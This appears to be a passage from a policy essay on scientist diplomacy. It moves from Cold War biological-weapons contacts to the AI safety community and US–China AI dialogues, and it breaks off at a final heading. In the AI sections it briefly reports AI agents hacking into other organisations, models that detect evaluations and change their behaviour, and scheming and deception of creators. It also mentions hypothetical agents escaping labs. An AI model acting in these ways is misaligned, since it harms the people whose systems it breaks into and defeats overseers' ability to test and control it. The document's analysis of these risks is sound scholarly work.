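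The minutes are unusually good evidence that cooperation carried over from arms control to biology, because they record the request, the existing relationship and the new meeting within six months. According to minutes from the National Academy of Sciences (1989), Lederberg later told his Soviet hosts that the biological groups were an offshoot of the arms control committees. The Soviet delegates at the first meeting were mostly eminent biologists and doctors whom the Academy had brought together for it. Other contacts existed, and Meselson had visited Moscow on his own in August 1986, but without those committees a regular series of meetings between the two countries' biologists would probably have taken much longer to arrange.

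The second full meeting, in May 1988, included a tour of the US Army's main laboratory for defence against biological weapons. The tour was brief and under heavy security, and the Soviet chairman said he would try to arrange a return visit, according to the National Academy of Sciences (1988). In October 1989 the Americans visited the Institute of Military Medicine in Leningrad.

They also discussed how much of a dangerous microbe a defensive laboratory should be allowed to keep. The American scientists proposed sorting microbes into three categories (extremely dangerous, serious and normal) and limiting the quantity of each. The two sides quickly agreed on most of the list. Then a Soviet colonel, Rayevskiy, objected that the limit for the "serious" category was too high because, by his estimate, it would allow a country to hold 500 tons of anthrax.

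### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet government was breaking the convention throughout these meetings. At the end of 1971, a few months before the government signed it, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme, according to Leitenberg's (2014) testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The programme violated the convention from the day it came into force in March 1975.

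Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation created in 1974 that looked like a civilian maker of medicines. Its secret programme, code-named Ferment, used genetic engineering to develop strains of microbes that had never existed in nature, according to a summary of Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's history of the programme from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland. Kenneth Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, counted more than forty sites, and his book *Biohazard* lists the Academy of Sciences among the institutions that took part.

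Leitenberg names a small group of the Academy's senior scientists among the forces that kept the programme going, along with a directorate of the General Staff and the commission that ran military industry. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and one of the Academy's vice-presidents, reportedly persuaded Brezhnev that the country needed biological weapons. Ovchinnikov also directed the Shemyakin Institute of Bioorganic Chemistry in Moscow, where CISAC's biologists met their Soviet counterparts in October 1986, though he was abroad at the time.

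The Americans had some warning. According to ConvergenceRI's *Averting biological warfare*, the *Wall Street Journal* had alleged that three laboratories under Ovchinnikov's direction were studying military uses of genetics. At the April 1986 meeting, Lederberg told the Soviet delegation that a reporter for the newspaper had launched an anti-Soviet campaign based on uncertainties. The Defense Intelligence Agency publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention by keeping an offensive programme in *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986).

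The scientists had a reasonable excuse for their doubts. The agency also accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for use in Southeast Asia, a claim for which UN investigators had found no conclusive evidence. Meselson and Perry Robinson later published a detailed rebuttal. A scientist who had looked into that charge and found it weak might well distrust the other charge.

The clearest failure concerned Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city where dozens of people had died of anthrax in 1979. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory there, while the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. At the October 1986 meeting, Nikiforov, a Soviet physician who had treated the victims, lectured for two hours and showed autopsy slides. According to the minutes (National Academy of Sciences, 1986), some Soviet delegates had learned about the outbreak only while preparing for the meeting.

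A few days later, Lederberg (1986) wrote that he was "left in very little doubt" that the doctors were describing an epidemic of intestinal anthrax, which people catch from food. He advised the United States to stop citing the outbreak as evidence of a violation, since it would look like propaganda if the Soviet account proved true. He added that confirming the account would not settle what the military laboratory was for, and suggested asking to inspect it. He was wrong about the outbreak, although his caution was sensible.

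The visit to Leningrad in October 1989 was equally misleading. Major General Vladimirov, the director of the Institute of Military Medicine, told the Americans that the institute did no classified work, and the laboratories they saw were comparatively primitive. Elsewhere in Leningrad, Vladimir Pasechnik ran a Biopreparat institute whose research had led to plague bacteria that antibiotics could not kill. He defected to Britain that autumn and told officials that the programme was ten times bigger than Western experts had thought (CounterVortex's *“BIONOIA” Part 5* summarises his account). Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush then pressed Gorbachev to open it up.

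One defector had revealed more than thirty years of scientific meetings. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, later confirmed that the Soviet biological weapons programme had existed, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes that the Russian government has since gone back to denying it. In 1992 Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk, where they found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory, which showed that the anthrax had come through the air.

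Pugwash deserves a little credit for that discovery. In Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, Meselson says Kaplan introduced him to a senior official from the Soviet commission on military industry who was in Geneva for a Pugwash meeting. When Meselson said he wanted to go to Sverdlovsk, the official replied, "Why not?" But Meselson made the trip only after the Soviet Union had dissolved, when many more people were free to talk.

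The contacts also failed to reassure the Soviet side. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that Soviet officials had expanded anthrax production partly because they falsely believed the United States was doing the same. American scientists could have told their Soviet colleagues that Nixon had ended the American programme, and some surely did, but officials who were lying about their own laboratories had little reason to believe them. In October 1976, while the Soviet programme was growing, Pugwash's newsletter (1976) still described the ban on biological weapons as something Pugwash had been able to achieve.

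### Which kind of carry-over has worked best?

Trust and access have the best record of starting new cooperation between rival states. CISAC's biological meetings grew directly out of its nuclear ones, as the minutes show. Pugwash's work on chemical weapons went further by helping negotiators design inspections that governments later adopted. Watson's career and the two-step climate treaties are not comparable, because governments had other people who could run a panel and other treaties they could copy.

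Crutzen's contribution to science was probably more original than anything Pugwash or CISAC produced, but it depended on a rare overlap between two subjects and would be hard to repeat on purpose. Designs copied from one problem to another have reached the most countries. But they have worked badly wherever the second problem lacked something the design relied on, such as a cheap substitute or goods that customs officers could stop.

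Trust did not help scientists find out whether a government was cheating. American seismologists could put instruments near the Soviet nuclear test site and take their own measurements, but the biologists had to rely on what their hosts told them. Lederberg had warned the Soviet delegation in 1986 that a plant big enough to make illegal weapons would be fairly small and hard to tell from a lawful laboratory. Some of the people he met probably knew no more about the weapons programme than he did, and those who did know had good reason to keep quiet.

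## Do AI safety researchers form an epistemic community?

AI safety researchers study how to stop artificial intelligence from causing harm. Many of them worry most about extreme AI risk, the risk of mass harm from advanced AI that people lose control of or misuse. Like the biologists who visited Soviet laboratories, they often see only what they are allowed to see, because a few companies own the most advanced systems and decide who may examine them.

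Whether these researchers fit Haas's definition depends on whom one includes. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, argues that people belong to the community by sharing certain fears about AI, so it has no exact boundary. A close-knit group based mainly in the San Francisco Bay Area and London comes fairly close to meeting the definition, but AI researchers as a whole do not.

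### Shared values

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the group's culture in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), looking at four settings where members meet and produce knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping movements had merged into one community. Its members drew on effective altruism, a movement to find how people can do the most good with their money and careers, and on longtermism, the view that people in the distant future matter greatly in moral decisions. They also shared a concern with existential risk, the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects.

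Members of this community tend to pick up values and technical knowledge together. Ahmed and colleagues describe an imaginary student who reads about superintelligence in a university club, joins the forums, and chooses a career to reduce the risk. She later builds language models at a technology company and reads safety papers in her spare time. Because members go on to work in companies, universities and policy organisations, their outlook reaches many of the people governments consult. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, cites the study as evidence that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming an intellectual monoculture.

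Ahmed and colleagues call the group an epistemic community, but they define the term more loosely than Haas does, by shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They also chose to study the part of the field where values were most alike. The field has since grown quickly. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, applications to MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. Some newcomers may want safer AI without accepting longtermism.

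Researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as biased or unexplained decisions, want to prevent harm too. But some of them think the attention given to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from people whom AI is already hurting. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the distraction argument. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, point out that the simplest definition of AI safety, as any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, fits poorly with how safety researchers talk about their field, because they tend to talk about catastrophes from future systems. The close-knit group therefore meets Haas's first criterion, but not everyone who works on the harms of AI shares its values.

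### Causal beliefs

The belief that most distinguishes safety researchers is that people could lose control of advanced AI without anyone intending it. Someone gives an AI system a goal, and the system pursues it by dangerous or illegal means that nobody asked for. As people delegate more decisions to such systems, these means can do more damage, and a sufficiently capable system might prevent anyone from stopping it. As an example, the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that some 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks largely on their own) at OpenAI hacked into another company that summer to solve a problem.

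Some safety researchers now make this argument very strongly. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and accused it and OpenAI of racing to build systems they cannot control. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

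The best evidence on what other AI researchers think comes from a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts. For the fourth survey, in December 2024, it invited 19,874 people who had published at leading venues and analysed 1,580 responses. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, gives a median estimate of 10% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 5% a year earlier. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

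These figures show that worry is common, but they reveal little about causal beliefs. A respondent who answered 10% might have been thinking of a system that escapes its makers, an engineered virus or a war. Answers also depended heavily on the wording of questions. Respondents gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and the survey probably included too few researchers from the leading companies.

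Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in an earlier round. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks, goes further and rejects the loss-of-control argument. He thinks that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human nature onto machines. Bengio and Hinton take the danger very seriously, so a difference in expertise does not explain the disagreement.

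Researchers who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about which danger matters most. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a team at MIT asked 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over three anonymous rounds, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. The experts thought that 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy. When the experts named their top three concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first but appeared on only 26.8% of the lists, followed by the concentration of power at 23.5%.

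Haas requires agreement only among a community's own members, so LeCun's dissent does not disqualify the safety researchers, most of whom accept the loss-of-control argument. But dissent from a Turing Award winner makes their advice easier to ignore. A government that dislikes the idea of limits on AI can find other experts to listen to, as South Africa's government did on AIDS.

### Standards of validity

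Ozone scientists could check one another's claims without permission from companies such as DuPont. A chemist who doubted that chlorine was causing the ozone hole could send up another instrument to measure the stratosphere. AI safety researchers rely mainly on evaluations, which test what a system can do or tends to do. Companies hold the most advanced systems, so they largely decide who tests them, for how long and with what access.

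The tests are also hard to interpret. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls AI auditing "developing but still immature". A result may depend on the tools and memory that testers give the system, and systems that do well on tests are often less reliable in real work. Some systems, unlike the chlorine atoms that ozone scientists study, can also tell when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 frequently remarked on being in a test, and concluded that its evaluations could not reliably show whether the model would behave as its makers intended.

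Apollo seems to have passed Haas's withdrawal test here. But the claim it gave up was reassuring, and a group that worries about AI can drop such a claim fairly easily. It would be more impressive if safety researchers dropped an alarming claim for the same reason. Transformer quotes researchers who doubt that they would. These critics compare studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its users, with ape-language studies from fifty years ago. They argue that a tight-knit group of worried people may read too much into odd behaviour. They take the risk seriously and want better evidence for it.

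Companies also influence which findings reach the public. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. Some researchers avoided projects they did not expect to pass this review. A government that reads the published work may therefore see a selection that suits the companies.

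Ordinary peer review would not solve all of these problems. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months, by which time companies may have released new models. Safety researchers often post results on preprint servers or on LessWrong, a web forum, where they get detailed criticism within days, but mostly from members of the same community. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* suggests that researchers publish their materials and disclose the results of adversarial testing, so that outsiders can challenge them. Until these practices are routine, the group shares methods but agrees only weakly on what would prove a claim wrong, so it largely fails Haas's third criterion.

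### A common policy aim

Haas told researchers to look for recurring names, and these are easy to find in AI safety. Bengio helped steer the Singapore Consensus, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs a scientific panel at the United Nations. Stephen Casper and Stephen Clare worked on both the Singapore document and the International AI Safety Report. Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft all contributed to Chan, Winter and colleagues' *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), which is about AI that speeds up its own development.

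The Singapore Consensus began at a conference in April 2025, where scientists agreed on research priorities in three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. More than 100 people from 13 countries took part in the second meeting, in May 2026. They included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, as well as officials from several governments. The steering committee and participants commented on drafts until the text reflected what most of them accepted. The new edition added a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse.

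Casper and colleagues describe the result as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". They look for research that rivals can share without giving up much, as Boeing and Airbus do with information on aviation safety. One example is hardware that would let a company or a state prove that it is keeping a promise without revealing its secrets. Chinese and American scientists are both part of this common project, but agreeing on research topics is easier than agreeing on prohibitions.

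The International AI Safety Report has a broader membership and is just as cautious about policy. Governments asked for it after the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in 2023. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated or supported the experts who contributed to the second edition, according to Xu (2026), in *Experts examine AI's potential risks*. A group of lead writers under Bengio combined the work of over 100 experts. This edition was published on 3 February 2026, and Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call it the largest global collaboration on AI safety so far. It reviews evidence on what AI systems can do, what risks they create and how well safeguards work, but makes no specific policy recommendations.

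Casper and colleagues write that 29 national governments back the International AI Safety Report. Some unconfirmed news reports said that the United States had declined to back the second edition. Xu's *China Daily* article about a Washington seminar on the report does not mention this.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026. The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions, and Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the panel's findings that the length of software task AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, and that reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. The panel also warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. But its chairs deliberately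 made no recommendations, because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. Within days, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues still objected that the report did not establish the panel's independence.

People outside these official bodies show less restraint. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower development and for independent outsiders to help evaluate models, according to Insider.gr's Greek reprint of a Bloomberg article. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told his staff that he was open to slowing down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems.

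A majority of this size is some way short of a consensus. A call to slow down also depends on more than expertise, because it requires a judgement about how much benefit people should give up to reduce a risk. According to *The Influence of Epistemic Communities on International Political Negotiations* (2023), a study of space debris, Haas holds that experts lose authority if their proposals do not follow strictly from what they know. AI safety researchers have no agreed figure comparable to the EPA's 85% cut in CFCs. They share a policy aim on research, testing and disclosure, but not on how fast companies should go or who should stop them, so they only partly meet the fourth criterion.

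### Are they too insular, or too close to the companies?

Roytburg and Miller measured the separation between safety and ethics researchers by looking at who writes papers together. They collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, classified them by keywords, and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two camps. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the share of collaborations within one camp to 90.7%, so a fairly small number of people account for much of the collaboration between the two fields.

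In the same data, however, 51% of researchers with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. Many researchers evidently think about both sets of problems, even if they rarely work with people from the other field. The study may understate the separation, though, because it leaves out preprints and forum posts, where safety researchers publish much of their work.

Transformer reports that researchers, funders and company staff often live, work and date within the same circles, and that most of the money comes from a few donors with ties to effective altruism. Transformer discloses that the largest of these donors is its own main funder. Close social ties and concentrated funding can make a popular idea look better supported than it is. The experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) valued conferences that bring safety and ethics researchers together, but felt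 the events still leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence".

The usual reply is that a small network can move quickly, because people who already trust each other can share results and hire without lengthy checks. That speed matters to anyone who expects dangerous systems within a few years. Frazier adds that the community is more varied than its critics suggest, with members in many countries and in fields from computer science to law. Both replies have some force, and Cross would also expect a cohesive group to have more influence. But cohesion does not help outsiders judge whether the group is right, and professional variety matters less if everyone learned about the problem from the same books and forums.

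Industry influence is the more serious charge, because the companies stand to gain or lose much from regulation. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. In 15 of them, experts said companies influenced American policy by setting its agenda, and in 10 they mentioned influence over academics. Most of the experts feared this would lead to weak rules or none, but most also thought the companies had not yet captured policy. Wei and colleagues accept that officials need the companies' technical knowledge.

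Critics also suspect that warnings from inside the companies are a form of advertising, because saying that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. This may explain some of what executives say, but it is a poor explanation of Coxon's resignation or Hubinger's public estimate, because few companies would want staff to tell customers that the product might kill them. Amodei's call for a slower pace is harder to interpret, because a company near the front of the AI race might gain if everyone had to slow down, as DuPont hoped to gain from limits on CFCs.

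### Did great-power rivalry sideline them?

Scholars have doubted the community's influence for some time. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) found that AI researchers met several of the conditions for influence, including access to senior decision-makers and an early start. But it noted doubts about whether those working on military AI were coherent enough to do what the arms controllers had done before the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

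In his thesis *Existential Risk*, Kalish (2025) compares the United States and China between 2015 and 2024. He argues that the AI safety community had many attributes of an epistemic community but failed to gain lasting influence over policy, and he blames governments for most of this failure. In the United States, the Biden administration was at first open to safety regulation, but political division, pressure to deregulate and the wish to use AI for strategic advantage later outweighed this. In China, experts took part in official institutions, but the government cared more about ideological conformity and national security. Kalish concludes that states can sideline even a strong community if its advice conflicts with their pursuit of power.

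Rivalry is probably too simple an explanation. It did not stop Soviet officials from letting in American seismologists in 1986. The European Union is not competing for military supremacy in AI, yet in 2026 it delayed its AI law's main duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. Commercial worries can delay regulation even without great-power rivalry. The community's own weaknesses also matter, especially its lack of agreed standards of proof and of a specific demand.

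Kalish may also underrate what Chinese scientists achieved. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces China's AI safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, to concerns a few scientists raised in the late 2010s. Their appearances at international meetings helped make safety a respectable subject for policy. After the 2023 summit, a group with foreign contacts developed the association. This is close to the process Haas describes, although safety remained less important to the government than economic growth. The International Dialogues on AI Safety give Chinese scientists another route to foreign colleagues.

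In Haas's account, officials often look for experts after a shock, and the events of 2026 were such a shock. By September the hacking incident and the researchers' warnings had moved the heads of two leading companies. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, also found that most of the national security experts questioned thought the risk of an AI catastrophe had reached or passed the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey, so the survey is not fully independent evidence.

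American policy that summer still looked much as Kalish would have predicted. In June President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary scheme under which developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to a new model before its release. The order rules out any compulsory licence. It came a month before the hacking incident, so it isn't evidence of how the government responded to that shock. The White House chose the Treasury and two security agencies to lead, and gave only a consultative role to the institute that houses the government's AI testing centre, even though the centre had made agreements to evaluate models from five leading companies. Transformer names Christiano as the centre's head of safety.

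## What have US–China scientist dialogues on extreme AI risk achieved?

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Two years earlier, senior scientists from both countries had met in Venice and asked for incident reporting, among many other things. Their meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), the best known of several unofficial channels between the two countries on AI. The order of events doesn't show that the scientists influenced the agreement, because the governments had other reasons to make it. AI companies had admitted that summer that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers, and the two presidents needed something to announce at a summit.

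### Five meetings of scientists

Bengio convened the first IDAIS meeting in October 2023 with Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu who had moved to Tsinghua. Yao had taught at Princeton until 2004 and Zhang had spent many years at Microsoft, so the group's ties came from careers in computer science. IDAIS therefore did not carry over from work on another danger, although its members have invoked Cold War scientists.

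The scientists almost certainly first met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The IDAIS website, the organisers' own record, gives that location, and the Ditchley Foundation helped run the event, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, places the meeting at Bletchley Park, probably because governments held their first AI Safety Summit there soon afterwards.

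About twenty people, most of them academics, signed the first statement, which called for "coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance" and made some technical and policy recommendations. Individual signatories were blunter in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, an announcement from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Bengio wanted developers to show that their approach was safe before they trained or released a system, and Russell added that developers who could not do so should not be allowed to build it.

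In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists turned this general worry into a list of prohibitions, which they called red lines. They said nobody should develop AI that can copy or improve itself without human involvement, seek power, deceive its creators, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or conduct cyberattacks. Geoffrey Hinton signed this time, as did the head of the Chinese company Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The next day the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to the organisers. This is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind, because hosts usually respond enthusiastically.

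In Venice in September 2024, the scientists discussed how governments could enforce such prohibitions. They proposed an international body that would bring together national AI safety authorities and ensure that states registered advanced models and prepared for emergencies. Developers would have to watch for early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be close to a red line. Above those thresholds, they would submit a safety case, a documented argument that the system is very unlikely to cause harm. Engineers already write these in other dangerous industries. The scientists also wanted independent funds for research on safety and verification, which would eventually grow to a third of global spending on AI research and development.

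In Shanghai in July 2025, the group narrowed its focus to deception. The signatories wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They asked governments to require safety tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and to agree on red lines that outsiders could verify. They also asked for research on systems that are safe by design. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists among the signatories Samuel Bowman of Anthropic and two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry. Afterwards, some of the scientists again met senior Chinese officials.

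The fifth meeting was held at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), all four original conveners signed the resulting declaration. It concerned attacks by people using AI, especially criminals, terrorists and lone individuals. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reprints the full text in Chinese and English. The scientists predicted that within a year, attackers with very few resources could carry out some cyberattacks previously possible only for states. They judged that some damage was already likely because preparation had lagged, and that biological misuse would follow more slowly.

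The scientists' requests in London were also the most detailed so far. They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of AI hacking ability that would trigger tests and a delayed release, and to write these into a legal compact, saying voluntary promises were not enough. Delay matters most for open-weight models, which cannot be recalled once people have downloaded them. The scientists also wanted security staff at hospitals or power companies to get early access to new models, so that they could repair their systems before attackers got the same tools. They called on the leading AI countries to share information on threats, and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

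The change of subject made cooperation easier to propose. A rule against self-improving AI would require each government to restrain its own companies and trust its rival to do the same. But criminals who shut down hospitals threaten both countries, and each government gains from better defences whatever the other does. The London requests were closer to what governments might accept, but this makes it harder to tell whether any later agreement reflects the scientists' influence, since the scientists may have moved towards the governments' positions.

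### The other unofficial channels

The longest-running dialogue on AI between the two countries began before IDAIS. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington research centre, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held 14 rounds of Track II talks on AI and international security. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the results from the Chinese side. The two groups have published project reports and three reports on AI terminology. The work on terms matters because a promise to limit "autonomous" systems means little if each side understands the word differently.

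Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, wrote shortly before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 that governments may increasingly mistake a technical failure for a hostile act. If an AI agent escaped from a laboratory and damaged a foreign power grid, the victims might not be able to tell whether anyone had ordered it. Xiao recommended better communication on major AI incidents and joint discussion of safety tests. The two governments announced something quite close to this four months later, and the IDAIS scientists had asked for similar measures.

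Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington research centre, has argued for a more modest use of such talks. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would make its own systems safer for its own reasons and the two would exchange information on threats and testing methods. Officials would handle the sensitive parts, and Track II groups would discuss the rest. Sheehan thinks the talks would help even without trust, because it is usually possible to tell whether an official has thought hard about a risk or has only learned to say that it matters.

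Several Chinese institutions also connect scientists to foreign colleagues. Brian Tse, who signed the Shanghai statement, founded Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and arranges contacts with researchers abroad. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of existing institutes whose leading figures include Yao and Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua who has signed three IDAIS statements. Scientists can also meet in third countries. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists among its participants Xudong Pan of Fudan University, who also signed the Shanghai statement.

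The channels have many participants in common. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who founded CISS, signed the IDAIS statements in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Carnegie's president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, signed in Venice. This overlap suggests a recognisable network, but it also means that similar recommendations from several channels are not independent support.

### What the governments have agreed

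Officials from the two countries held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States reportedly sent technical experts while China sent foreign-policy experts, so the American specialists had few counterparts to discuss model testing with. The talks then lapsed, although Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi met in Busan in 2025, both governments promised further cooperation on AI.

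Accounts of the May 2026 Beijing summit differ slightly. Xiao and colleagues and Sheehan write that the two leaders agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the leaders discussed the idea but did not formalise it. The leaders most likely agreed in principle and left the details to others.

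On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Before the leaders met, he named AI agents acting out of control and cyberattacks by non-state groups as two of the risks under discussion, according to Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026).

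Trump and Xi approved the plan in Washington five days later. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House used "super intelligence", the president's preferred name for AI, and said the next meeting would take place by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly the same, though China's keeps the term "AI" and puts the next exchange in November. Both governments committed to a dialogue on risks and benefits and to a channel for incidents. The White House did not explain who would run the channel or which incidents it would cover.

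Outside experts have suggested how the channel might work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gets into websites or other internet systems in either country without permission. The two governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks both presidents should hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems.

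About a week before the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting of 18–19 November, Bessent went a little further. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as telling the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". These were American expectations, and he did not announce a joint text.

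Version 3.0 of China's own AI Safety Governance Framework also lists self-improvement and the deception of evaluators among the risks of advanced AI. In July 2026, the chair of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai said in a statement that AI must always remain under human control and that the newest systems could threaten critical infrastructure.

### Requests and results

Comparing the scientists' main requests with the September texts and Bessent's November speech shows how much of their programme the two governments have taken up together.

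| What the scientists asked for | Where they asked | What the two governments have said |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and shared information on threats | Venice, London | They will set up a channel for incidents, with no published threshold or operator |
| Compulsory tests before release | Venice, Shanghai, London | Bessent expects an exchange of best practices, but no requirement |
| Human control of advanced AI | Shanghai | Bessent expects an exchange of practices |
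| Joint work against cyberattacks by non-state groups | London | Officials discussed the risk before the summit, but announced no joint measures |
| An international body of AI safety authorities | Venice | A dialogue between two governments |
| Red lines for AI development | Beijing, Shanghai | Nothing |
| Ways to verify other states' claims about safety | Venice, Shanghai | Nothing |
| Research funds worth a third of AI development spending | Venice | Nothing |
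| Compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | London | Nothing |

The governments have acted on requests that required little of them, but not on those that would limit what either country could build. Negotiations usually start this way, as they did with the Vienna Convention on ozone. The Beijing red lines would also be hard to adopt as written, because a government would first have to decide how much AI self-improvement crosses the line.

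The scientists have kept asking for more. In October 2026 about 400 researchers from 34 countries called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems and keep a register of serious security incidents. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) lists Bengio and Hinton among them. Their letter came after the summit and could not have influenced the September agreement, but it shows how far that agreement fell short of what they wanted.

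### Did the scientists make the difference?

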